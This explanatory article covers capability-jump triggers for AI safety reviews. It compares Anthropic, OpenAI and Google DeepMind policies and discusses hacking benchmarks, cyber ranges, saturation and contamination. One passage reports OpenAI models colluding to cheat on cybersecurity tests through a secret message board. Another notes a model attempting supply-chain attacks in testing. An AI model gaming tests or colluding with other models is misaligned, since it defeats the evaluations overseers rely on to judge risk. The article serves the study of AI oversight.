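# Using the size of a capability jump between AI model versions to trigger oversight

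## What a capability-jump trigger is and what it is made of

A capability-jump trigger is a rule that starts a safety review when a new version of an AI model is more capable, by a set amount, than an earlier model that has already been reviewed. Companies that build the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, test them for abilities that could do severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks without human help. A thorough round of these tests can take weeks. New versions can arrive almost as fast, and many improve only slightly on the previous one. A jump trigger is used to decide which versions need a thorough round of tests and which can rely on the results of the last round.

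In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to decide whether an updated model needed a new full assessment. It had published a full assessment of Claude Opus 4 in May and wanted to release an update, Claude Opus 4.1. Its safety policy at the time required a new comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 did not meet that threshold, so the policy required no further testing. The company ran automated tests anyway to track changes in capabilities and check its assumptions, and it released the update under the same safety standard as Opus 4.

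*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls this kind of comparison a *relative capability assessment*. Testers compare a new model's results with those of a model they have already evaluated, and infer the new model's risk from the difference. The new model passes if it is weaker than a model already judged safe without any safeguards, or if it is about as strong as a model that specific safeguards have made safe and the developer gives it the same safeguards.

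A model stronger than every reference model is harder to assess. The Forum's advice then depends on how close the model might be to a dangerous level of capability, and on how well test scores predict what it could do in the real world. If the model is far below that level, a modest gain may not need deeper testing, since even a large measurement error would not put the model near it. A jump trigger is a size of improvement, fixed in advance, that prompts a fuller assessment however distant the danger looks. The Forum adds that many developers may also set one, or set a period of time that has the same effect.

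### Four kinds of trigger

A jump trigger depends on the difference in capability between two models. An *absolute threshold* instead starts a review at a fixed level of capability, whatever the previous model could do, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training build a biological weapon. A *rate trigger* starts a review when capability rises faster per unit of time than a baseline trend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains such a test, set at double the earlier rate of progress. A *compute threshold* depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and needs no capability test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses one example, the European Union's figure of 10²⁵ operations.

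Company safety policies rely mostly on absolute thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds. A jump trigger can supplement an absolute threshold by determining when the company must check whether a model has reached it.

The four can give different results for the same model. Small, steady improvements can carry a model over an absolute threshold without a large jump or a break in the trend. An improvement from very poor to mediocre trips a jump trigger even though the model is still far below every absolute threshold.

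### The six parts

Every jump trigger has six parts: the event that prompts a check, the reference model, the test, the scale, the size of gain required, and the consequence. Suppose a company has fully reviewed model A, which scores 40 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill. The company must do a new review of any version that scores at least 10 points above the last reviewed model. Over the following months, it builds version B, which scores 47, and then version C, which scores 52.

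Some event has to prompt the company to run the test on which B scores 47. In this example, the event is a planned release, but it could also be a point in training, a calendar date, or a change to the software around a model already in use. The template policy *Safety Security Framework* (2025) places trigger points throughout development and deployment, some for light tests and some for full ones.

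A *model version* is a trained model in one particular state. A company first trains a model on a huge body of text and other data, then puts it through *post-training*, further rounds of training that teach it to follow instructions, use tools and behave as an assistant. The company saves snapshots along the way, which produces many versions. Since post-training can resume at any time, a new version may be much more capable even if the company hasn't trained a new model from scratch.

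The reference model is A because it is the last model the company reviewed. B scores 7 points higher than A, so the company releases it without a new review. C scores 12 points higher than A, which triggers a new review even though C is only 5 points better than B. If the company had compared C with B instead, C would not have triggered a review, and the company's only full review would describe a model 12 points weaker than the one on sale.

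Real developers have this choice too. Anthropic reported that on skills such as writing exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a break-in), Claude Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview, so the size of the jump depends on which earlier model is the baseline. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8, it used the strongest earlier model as the baseline and concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. This baseline is sensible as long as the Forum's condition holds and the new model gets safeguards to match the old one's.

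Comparing a new model with a rival's helps a company judge how much risk the release adds to the world, but not whether the company's own earlier review covers the new version. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines provisions that let a company lower its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of reference. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, a training company's summary of Anthropic's results, compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 on two tests. The success rate rose from 8.8% to 88.4% on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and from 78.1% to 83.8% on recreating known security flaws. The first increase, 79.6 points, would trigger the invented company's 10-point rule, but the second, 5.7 points, would not.

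A trigger also needs a scale for measuring the jump. Raw points are the simplest, but going from 40 to 50 may require far less added skill than going from 85 to 95, and a 10-point gain on one test is not obviously comparable to any particular gain on another. Some developers therefore convert the gain into a common unit such as effective compute, which expresses it as the multiple of the old model's training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

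A threshold of 3 points instead of 10 would have made the company review nearly every model, including B, while a threshold of 20 would have let C through without review. The Forum reports that developers may lean towards testing too many models, because missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test. The threshold also has to be larger than the random variation in test scores, or chance alone will trigger some reviews.

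C must then go through a full review. *Silent Updates* (2026), a proposal for rules on changes to deployed AI systems, includes similar *capability triggers*, which start a complete re-evaluation when results on a set of benchmarks shift enough. Tripping the rule means that the company can no longer rely on A's review to show that C is safe, not that C is dangerous. Once the new review is finished, C becomes the reference, and a later version trips the rule if it scores 62 or more.

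### What the tests consist of

The test in the example used one score from one exam. Such an exam is roughly a *benchmark*, which is a standard set of questions or tasks, scored in a fixed way so that testers can compare models over time. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run, and most can run automatically.

Many of the hacking tasks are *capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks*, in which the model attacks a small, self-contained target and succeeds by finding a hidden string of text. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that these exercises reproduce only limited aspects of real attacks. A *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which testers can watch and score a multi-step attack, is closer to a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used one to test Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

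An *uplift study* measures how much a model helps people with a task. One group attempts the task with the model, another without it or with an older model, and the difference in their results is the uplift. In the Forum's example, biology novices with AI assistance attempt technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen, while a control group has only ordinary online resources.

All of these results depend on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may still know the answer, so some developers keep low-refusal copies for testing. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate the risk unless they also test copies trained to excel at a dangerous task.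 A jump trigger requires equal elicitation effort for both models, because if testers give C better tools than they gave A, part of the 12-point gain comes from the tools.

Tests can also reach *saturation*, meaning that models score so high that the test can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, another hard benchmark. Saturation can disable a jump trigger without anyone deciding to disable it. On the invented company's 100-point test, once the reference model scores above 90, no successor can score 10 points higher.

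### Why not review every version in full

Developers would use a relative capability assessment mostly to save time. The Forum estimates that this kind of assessment, which uses mostly automated benchmarks, takes days. A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a particular skill whose absence, experts judge, is what holds attackers back. It takes a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a dangerous level, and longer if the first results are worrying. In a *threat simulation assessment*, people, or the model alone, act out a large part of an attack from start to finish. The Forum doubts that it is feasible for developers to do this for every model.

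Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed about a month for comprehensive testing and the decision that followed. By comparison, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 came out only six weeks after Opus 4.7, with another 244-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests.

A full review would also repeat much of the earlier one, which already covers who might misuse the model and how, the skills they would need, and the safeguards that stand in their way. A small update leaves most of that unchanged, so reviewers can focus on the differences. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* does this for the company's internal safety evaluations, listing scores as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro and reporting results consistent with the original assessment. Anthropic likewise says it may leave out laborious studies such as uplift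 trials for models that do not push the capability frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its view of the risk. This saves work, but it depends on simpler tests correctly identifying those models.

### When a small step crosses a dangerous line

The main worry about jump triggers is that a model can become dangerous through a gain too small to set them off. Suppose a model becomes a serious threat at a score of 60 on the invented company's test. Version C, which scored 52, has been reviewed and is now the reference. The next version, D, scores 61, a gain of 9 points, which is one short of the trigger. The company releases D without a new review, relying on the one that correctly found C harmless.

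The Frontier Model Forum accepts that as a model nears a threshold of concern, small benchmark gains may be meaningful progress towards it. A new kind of ability is even harder to measure, because it may not show up in benchmark scores at all. A model that has just learned to operate a computer might look no better on the usual benchmarks, or even weaker, so the Forum recommends that experts judge such cases separately. The *Silent Updates* proposal addresses this with a second condition, under which a new dangerous capability triggers a re-evaluation regardless of how much benchmark scores change.

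Other remedies aim to give more warning before a model reaches a dangerous threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve company policies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) call for safety margins in thresholds because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests finer-grained tripwires below the threshold, based on skills that are not dangerous in themselves but are necessary for the dangerous action.

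A company can also shrink the permitted step as its models approach the danger level. If its last review put the reference model 30 points below that level, a 10-point trigger leaves plenty of room. At 8 points below, where C stood, the same trigger is too large, and the company should have cut it to 3 or 4 before building D. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual permitted increase until stronger safeguards were in place. Shrinking the step only works if the reviewers know roughly where the danger level is, which they can't know for a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

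## How AI companies have written the trigger into their safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) published their first safety policies between September 2023 and May 2024. All three policies tied new tests to increases in effective compute by a set multiple. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the multiples with phrases such as "significantly more capable", and company staff decide which models the phrases cover.

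### The first rules: 2x, 4x and 6x

Anthropic's September 2023 policy called for new tests after every 4x gain in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It also called for a 6x buffer between a model that passed the tests and a dangerous level of capability. Because the buffer was larger than the gain that triggered new tests, a model that barely passed should have been due for testing again before it could become dangerous.

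OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which committed the company to running evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training. This included running them whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Testers were to evaluate the worst case they knew of, such as a copy of the model fine-tuned for one kind of misuse with no safeguards in place, and a dedicated team was to report to the company's leaders every month. OpenAI did not name a reference model, so it is unclear whether the doubling was measured from the last model tested, the last model released or some other starting point.

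Google DeepMind chose the largest multiple. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, the company wrote that it was "aiming" to test its models after every 6x gain in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It roughly estimated that a 6x gain corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The company planned to make its "early warning evaluations" easy enough that a model would pass them while it was still at least 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, short of a dangerous level. A model that failed them would then not reach that level before the next round of tests.

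The choice of multiple greatly affects the amount of testing. If a company's models steadily gain 64x in effective compute, a 2x rule requires about six rounds of tests, a 4x rule three and a 6x rule two. This comparison assumes that the companies measure effective compute in the same way, which they had not agreed to do.

The critique *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* objected that the 6x and three-month schedule was an aim, not a commitment. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and planned to have it working by early 2025. It has since replaced this version. Version 2.0 refers to models flagged by an "alert threshold", a level to reach rather than a gain over an earlier model. In practice the company still compares versions, as in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

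In August 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the three policies, with excerpts. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and it had helped invent this type of policy. Sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul to test their models for severe risks, but only these three had published detailed policies by then. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, and a later edition of METR's comparison cites the new text.

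### Anthropic's 4x rule and its six-month clock

Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite of its policy kept the 4x multiple but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over improving their methods. It also dropped the 6x buffer, because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer a model needed.

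Both changes followed a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the 6x buffer. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. The company judged that each of these lapses posed at most a minimal risk to safety.

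Version 2.2 of the policy applied from May 2025 until February 2026. This was the version with the "notably more capable" test, which Claude Opus 4.1 did not meet. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable than the last comprehensively assessed one if it met at least one of two conditions:

- It had gained 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.
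- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the six months on the calendar and admitted that it did not yet have a more precise way to estimate the impact of these improvements. This was a serious gap, because the 4x condition applied to a *pretrained* model, before any post-training. If a new post-training method had made a model far better at hacking two months after its last full assessment, the model might have met neither condition. The policy then relied on the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out, who could order a comprehensive assessment at any time but could not skip one that the conditions required.

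Anthropic also had not settled how to measure whether a model met the 4x condition. It planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets, but called the method an open research question and reserved the right to adopt a different metric.

When a model met either condition, staff had to map the ways someone could misuse it, test whether it had the necessary skills, try to draw out its full ability using copies without safety training, and forecast how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round. The policy aimed for the tests and the decision to take a month but did not require it. If the company could not show that the model was far enough below a dangerous level, it had to treat the model as having crossed that level and apply stronger safeguards. A 4x gain could therefore lead to tighter security even if nobody had shown that the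 model was dangerous.

### OpenAI drops the multiple

OpenAI had already given up its number by then. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, came out in April 2025 and contains no multiple of effective compute in its rule on which systems to test. The rule covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, however little it improves on the last one. The size of the improvement matters mainly for two other groups of systems:

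- AI agents, including those that OpenAI uses only internally, if they represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier".
- Incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

Because of the word "unexpectedly", the trigger does not cover an update that OpenAI expects to be much stronger. Such an update may still need testing under the framework's general rule, which covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Somebody also has to test an update to notice an unexpected gain, and the trigger does not specify a test for this.

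OpenAI rewrote its approach to testing because it could now release better models more often, as advances in reasoning unlocked new capabilities with less training. It wanted automated tests that could keep up with the faster releases, and occasional deeper investigations to check those tests. Capability gains from reasoning also fit poorly into a rule based on pretraining, as Anthropic's missing metric showed.

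Each model that the framework covers goes through the automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. These scores are absolute thresholds, and they have largely taken over the 2x rule's role. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reported that an upcoming model, Astra, had made significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI based the announcement on the level Astra might have reached. After a few days of results, it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the framework.

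In a May document explaining how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework, now in its second version, "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic began to rely more on judgement before it formally changed its policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. This trigger measured the jump from a fixed reference model but set no numerical threshold. Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and that doing so required assessments more subjective than it would like. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026.

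Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy and dropped the 4x rule. Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The report describes the capabilities and behaviour of the company's models, the safeguards around them and the remaining risk. It covers all publicly deployed models, as well as internal models whose risks significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. Anthropic must keep to this schedule even if no model has improved much.

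Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis of a new model's risks if it publicly deploys the model and determines that it is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. An earlier analysis counts only if it covers chemical or biological weapons, *high-stakes misalignment* (roughly, the danger that a widely trusted AI system carries out sabotage) or automated research. It can appear in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. The policy does not define "significantly" or name the tests on which the model must be more capable.

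The parallel rule for internal models compares risks instead of capabilities. It applies when a model used inside the company could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model already analysed. A model that is no more capable than its predecessor but more inclined to deceive its users could therefore trigger the rule. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis, counted from when it determines that the rule applies rather than from when it starts using the model.

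The comparison has changed even within the version 3 series. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a newly released model with the models in "the most recent Risk Report". It now compares the new model with every model it has publicly analysed, including in system cards. Almost every release can therefore become the new reference model, which makes it easier for small gains to add up without triggering an analysis.

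By August 2026, Anthropic had built two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2, and was using the stronger one, Model 2, heavily inside the company. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than Claude Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month analyses Model 2 alongside Mythos 5. Readers can tell from "noticeable improvement" that capability increased, but not whether a 4x rule would have required a full assessment.

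### What the companies gained and lost

The strongest argument for judgement is that the numbers never covered everything. Anthropic had no metric for half of its rule, and it could not reliably establish the 6x buffer. Staff who use judgement can take a leap in post-training into account as soon as they see it. Anthropic argued in 2024 that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that specific methods soon became outdated. In version 3 it applies similar reasoning to the whole policy, writing that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

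Anthropic also presented version 3.0 as a way to make its decisions more open and accountable. Under version 2.2, a jump led first to an internal report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whereas under version 3.4 it leads to a published analysis that outsiders can criticise.

Anthropic's policy still includes a schedule, but it now applies to Risk Reports. Under version 2.2, up to six months of improvements could accumulate before a full assessment, which then took about another month. A Risk Report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model just after one report's cutoff date and publishes the next report six months after that one, the model can wait about seven months to appear in a report. The longest wait is about the same as before, although the model's own system card will usually come out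 much sooner.

Anthropic could report that its 2024 evaluations were three days late because its policy then set a limit of three months. The phrase "significantly more capable" provides no such clear test of compliance. A company can decide that a model falls short of it, and an outsider who disagrees has no figure to cite. Version 3.4 provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that staff had made a determination, but could not assess whether it was correct.

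This loss is limited for the 4x condition, because outsiders could not have checked that number either. Anthropic measured effective compute itself, with a method it was still developing. The consequences of meeting the condition changed more. A 4x gain used to require a comprehensive round of tests, and stronger safeguards if the results were not reassuring. A "significantly more capable" model now requires a published analysis, which may rest on extensive testing but does not have to follow the four steps of the old assessment. Anthropic also now decides whether a model has triggered the rule.

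Outside reactions to the rewrite were mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some readers, but argued that the old rules had never been as binding as they seemed, because Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

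OpenAI's rewrite drew a harsher response. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version better organised and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it also called the framework "underspecified", and argued that OpenAI had not committed to much because it had not said how certain it must be that its safeguards work. The same complaint applies to the framework's jump trigger, because OpenAI promises to test after a "substantial" increase but leaves the Safety Advisory Group to decide what counts as substantial.

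### How easy the changes are to find

A company can weaken a trigger by editing its policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and recording the differences in a changelog. Even so, the changes to the trigger took some effort to find. Anthropic published a *redline*, a copy with the edits marked, for each revision from version 3.1 to version 3.3, but its list of versions shows none for version 3.0, which removed the 4x rule. The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation.

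The later change of reference model is also easy to miss. In the changelog for version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic writes that the update "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", meaning the analyses published between Risk Reports. This is probably the update in which Anthropic widened the comparison to include models analysed in system cards. Anthropic does not explain in the entry whether the refinement makes an analysis more or less likely, so readers have to compare the two texts.

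Practice can also differ from the written policy. Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of how well models work on their own. It did not revise its policy at the time, although one reading of the text required it to. Anthropic considered the new tests stronger, and outsiders learned of the change because the company chose to disclose it in its 2024 review.

### The rules side by side

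The table lists the rules in the order the companies adopted them. Version 3.4 appears twice because its rules differ for released and internal models. Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2, 2026.

| Company and policy | Reference model | Measure | Size of jump | Clock | Consequence | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta framework (December 2023) | Not named | Effective compute | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Monthly internal report | Evaluations of worst-case versions of the model | Replaced in April 2025 |
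| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (May 2024) | Implicitly, the model at the last round of tests | Effective compute | 6x, as an aim | Every three months of fine-tuning, as an aim | Early warning evaluations | Replaced |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The capability frontier for agents; implicitly, the earlier model for updates | Judgement, with the Safety Advisory Group settling doubtful cases | "Substantial" for agents, "unexpectedly significant" for updates | No fixed interval | Automated tests, then deeper ones if the group asks for them | In force |
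| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment | Effective compute | 4x or more | Six months of accumulated improvements | Comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), released models | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | Judgement of capability | "Significantly more capable" | Risk Report every three to six months | Published analysis of the model's risks | In force |
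| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), internal models | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | Judgement of risk | Risks that "significantly exceed" earlier ones | 30 days from the determination | Published analysis of the model's risks | In force |

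## Measuring a jump with hacking challenges and cyber ranges

Somebody has to give the new model and the reference model the same tasks, whether a policy sets a number or uses a phrase such as "significantly more capable". Hacking suits this comparison because a computer can usually check whether a break-in worked. The two main tests, capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and cyber ranges, can produce very different measurements of the same jump.

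### How testers build and score a hacking task

To build a CTF task, a tester sets up a target with a weakness, such as a website that passes whatever a visitor types straight to its database, and places the hidden string, or flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. The model gets a command line, some tools and a limit on *tokens*, the fragments of text it reads and writes. It works until it submits the flag or uses up its tokens. A script compares the submitted string with the real one, so nobody has to grade the attempt.

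The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow tasks of this kind, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It runs recent models five times and reports the average success rate for each tier.

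Some testers also count the tasks that a model solves at least once. A model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. An attacker who can retry freely cares more about the chance of at least one success. That chance rises with the number of attempts, so a company has to give both models the same number of tries before it compares them.

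Grading a challenge's difficulty is harder than checking whether a model solved it. The security company Irregular sorts the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite by predicted difficulty, from Easy to Elite. The challenges use real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. For that model, at least, the labels had little relation to actual difficulty. A trigger that gave extra weight to gains on Hard challenges would have relied on the testers' guesses about what is hard for a model, and these can be wrong because models often struggle with things that people do quickly.

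### Scores of successive models

No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model scored about 93% on the practitioner tier.

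AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch reports that it averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. With GPT-5.4 as the reference model, the gain is 19 points, which would trigger the invented company's 10-point rule.

GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead over Mythos Preview is much less certain. AISI's two published figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than 4 points. Without error bars, a 2.8-point lead is not enough evidence of a jump.

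### How saturation hides a jump

Every current frontier model has fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder. Including those tasks in an average over the whole suite makes a jump look smaller. If both models get everything right on half of the tasks, a 20-point gain on the other half raises the overall score by only 10 points. If three quarters of the tasks are that easy, the same gain on the rest raises it by only 5 points, and the invented company releases the model without a review.

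Scores on some suites can't go any higher. Gooding, writing for the security company Socket, reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to exploit software flaws.

Irregular tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several suites, so its tests are a good illustration of measuring a jump. The suites include its Atomic Challenges, which are short tasks with a well-defined goal, and CyScenarioBench, which consists of long attacks with many stages.

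| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | 51% | 52% | 1 |
| Atomic Challenges, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% | 6 |
| Atomic Challenges, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% | 15 |
| FrontierCyber, share of all challenges solved | 15% | 38% | 23 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% | 32 |

Three of these gains would have triggered the 10-point rule. The other two fell short for different reasons. On network attack simulation, Sol was already within 6 points of the maximum score and Astra reached it, so the result doesn't show how large the jump was. On evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, Astra gained 1 of a possible 49 points, which is fairly good evidence that this skill barely improved.

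The long scenarios also test whether a model can use its skills in sequence and recover from its own mistakes, which the short tasks do not. A model may write code and analyse a network well but fail when it has to do both in order. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that task-only tests hide such failures and "underestimate operational risk", because the risk comes from how a model sequences its skills. A jump trigger based only on short tasks could therefore miss a new model that is much better at chaining steps together but scores about the same on each separate step.

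### How leaked solutions create a false jump

Benchmark scores can also jump without a matching gain in capability. Many CTF tasks come from public competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions. If a solution ends up in a model's training data, the model may solve the task from memory.

This *contamination* is a particular problem for jump triggers because it tends to raise the newer model's score more. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks and the reference model solves 16, or 40%. After that model's training ends, write-ups of five of the unsolved tasks appear online. The next model is no better at hacking, but it solves the same 16 tasks and recalls the answers to those five. Its score is 52.5%, so the company starts a full review.

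An inflated score can trigger an unnecessary review, which only wastes time, but it does more harm when it becomes the reference for the next model. If the company has replaced the leaked tasks by then, a model that really is 10 points better may score 50% on the new suite, below the 52.5% on record. The company can avoid this by running the old model again on the new tasks.

Models can also pass answers to each other. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), OpenAI took weeks to notice that a group of its models was colluding to cheat on cybersecurity tests by sharing notes on a secret message board.

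Keeping tasks private, or writing new ones after the model's training data ends, helps keep solutions out of that data. Some FrontierCyber challenges go further by requiring the model to find a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so nobody has written the solution yet. This protection is temporary, because Irregular reports the flaws that models find, and the software's makers will presumably fix and publish them. Irregular tested Sol and Astra on the same snapshot of the suite, so the targets, at least, were the same for both.

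### Hacking skill measured in hours

AISI also converts its task results into a time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI measured by timing experts for over a third of the tasks and took from experts' estimates for the rest. AISI estimates the time horizon from the model's success rates on short and long tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

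In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length at the first rate and nearly 6 times at the second. The second estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent analysis, found a doubling time of about five months by combining five sets of tasks, which ranged from commands that take a person seconds to challenges that take many hours.

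Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because it had run out of hard tasks. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 80%, a tester needs tasks that the model fails more than a fifth of the time.

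AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without the limit, their success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but it holds recent models back more because they benefit most from a larger token budget. The latest jumps are therefore probably bigger than those measured under the limit.

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees that there was a sudden jump and argues that the latest models are in line with long-term trends. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in about a year. The forecast was largely right. However, that evidence is about programming, and hacking ability may have progressed differently. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's time horizons for software tasks, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months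 to 4.

This disagreement matters little for a jump trigger. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is exactly on trend and comes out five months after the reference model will have about twice its horizon. A company that has reviewed only the older model still knows little about the newer one.

### The 32-step corporate network

AISI built its first well-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", to test whether models could combine the skills that the short tasks measure separately. Folkerts and co-authors described it in a 2026 paper. According to The Decoder, the range simulates a small company's network, with around 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections). The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

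The model starts with access to the network but no passwords or other credentials. It has to explore the network, find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, use them to move between machines, and reach a protected database. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that every model starts from the same entry point. This makes the results comparable, but the range doesn't measure how well a model can get into a network.

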